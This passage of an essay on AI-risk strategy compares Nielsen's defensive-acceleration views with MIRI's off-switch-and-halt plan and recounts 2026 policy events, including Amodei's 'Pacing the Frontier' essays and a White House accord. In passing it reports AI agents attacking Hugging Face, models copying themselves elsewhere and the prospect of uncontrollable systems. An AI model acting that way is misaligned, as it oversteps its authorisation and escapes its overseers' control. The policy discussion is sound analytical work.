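Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, uses "d/acc" to mean defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralisation. His idea, Bostrom's and Nielsen's share the basic aim of changing which technologies arrive first. Nielsen groups all three in one broad category, along with pausing AI.

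Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. That should worry Nielsen too, because he can expect less from air filters and faster vaccines the more likely recipes for ruin are. Halting AI development might then be safer than racing to build defences.

MIRI's proposed halt has two stages. In the first, governments build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional ability to monitor AI development, evaluate it and enforce limits. They could do this mainly through chips, because training an advanced model takes many thousands of specialised ones, which are hard to hide. In the second stage they use the switch. Building it wouldn't commit anyone to the second stage, and Barnett and Scher argue that it would be useful even to people who doubt that AI systems will go rogue, since it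 would also help against terrorism and instability between states. They compare the halt with three other paths:

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
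| States slow each other down by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Lock-in means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for instance under a stable global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher's ratings are their own judgements and favour the plan they prefer, so they are weak evidence that the plan would work. The ratings do show that people who fear rogue machines most can also have other reasons for a halt. Barnett and Scher accept that a halt would be hard to carry out, would delay AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy.

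### What both sides could support

Nielsen and the people who put control first could support many of the same measures. A slowdown gives alignment researchers more time to work and everyone else more time to prepare. Better security would keep a powerful model away from terrorists and might also make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Both sides could support an off switch, although Nielsen would want to know who controlled it and what prevented them from abusing it.

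They disagree most clearly about alignment teams inside AI companies. Someone who expects a singleton soon would want the best researchers to work wherever the strongest models are. Nielsen has heard people at the companies say that only insiders can contribute meaningfully to safety. He thinks companies encourage this belief because it suits them, and he fears that money for alignment teams mostly pays for a faster product. A funder who takes both views seriously could pay for university research on hidden aims that no customer would notice. That would build expertise outside the companies, though the researchers would need access to the companies' models.

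The two groups also disagree about publishing models' weights. Nielsen cautiously favours it, while Barnett and Scher of MIRI expect the open release of highly capable models to drastically increase the danger from malicious people. It is slightly surprising that MIRI worries more than Nielsen here about who gets the power.

Even people who want a slowdown of the same length may want to use it differently. Two extra years could go toward working out what goals models have or toward building vaccine factories, but neither would substitute for the other.

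### The reasons people gave in 2026

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported building it. The Center for AI Safety reported that the call had more than 50,000 signatures. The condition about control reflects the fear of a superintelligence going rogue, but under the requirement for public support, a majority of the public could also reject one that would obey people.

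In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies made a narrower request in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", about a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports. Fortune (2026) stresses that they wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary. Their request resembles the first stage of MIRI's plan without a commitment to the second.

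They named loss of control as the danger. 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* quotes their warning that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They were less specific about how to use the extra time from a slowdown. They mention addressing emerging risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026), which could include much of what Nielsen wants.

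Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the letter and went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and this development could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. The second is the Hugging Face attack, which convinced him that a swarm of agents more capable than the one involved, but no worse aligned, could do catastrophic damage. Both reasons concern loss of control, although he also lists cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among AI's serious risks.

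In January his emphasis had been closer to Nielsen's. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him saying that humanity would soon have "almost unimaginable power" and that it was deeply unclear whether society was ready. The events of the summer are probably enough to explain the change. The head of an AI company may also find it easier to argue that its product needs more careful alignment than to argue that nobody should have so much power.

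Amodei says that pausing made little sense in 2023 because studying alignment on the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He also wants the public to have more time to decide how to use AI, but he only explains how the time would help with alignment. Nielsen would presumably welcome the slowdown but want to spend more of the time on defences outside the companies.

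Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access to work inside them, democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the United States and its allies would then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He doesn't want China to overtake the United States in the meantime. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

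Other AI executives backed him, but the governments whose agreement he needed were much less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. If a rival can see a slowdown as a bid for supremacy, it would find a superintelligence designed to prevent all rivals even harder to accept, however well aligned that system was.

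### From the accord to December

On 29 September Trump unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test models.

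The accord covers both kinds of danger. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to make sure the models don't break into computer systems without authorisation. But all four layers of oversight apply only to the companies' own systems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is close to the view, which Nielsen rejects, that a developer can build safety into a product. The signatories also did not agree to slow down. Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

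By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, the first of Amodei's three steps. But in early December the blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies weren't giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. The United States and China had set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which lets them discuss an accident but doesn't limit what either can build.

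*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for the most advanced AI. All five regulate how companies develop AI. Amodei argues that a developer's safeguards determine whether people can misuse its system, whereas Nielsen expects other people to remove those safeguards or build systems without them. But Amodei adds that well-directed AI will be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. This is a weaker version of the hope for an aligned guardian, and it doesn't require one system to rule the world.

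He also continues to reject a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Such a pause would remove his first reason, so his answer would depend on how much he trusts companies to build superintelligence safely and whether he thinks the benefits can wait.
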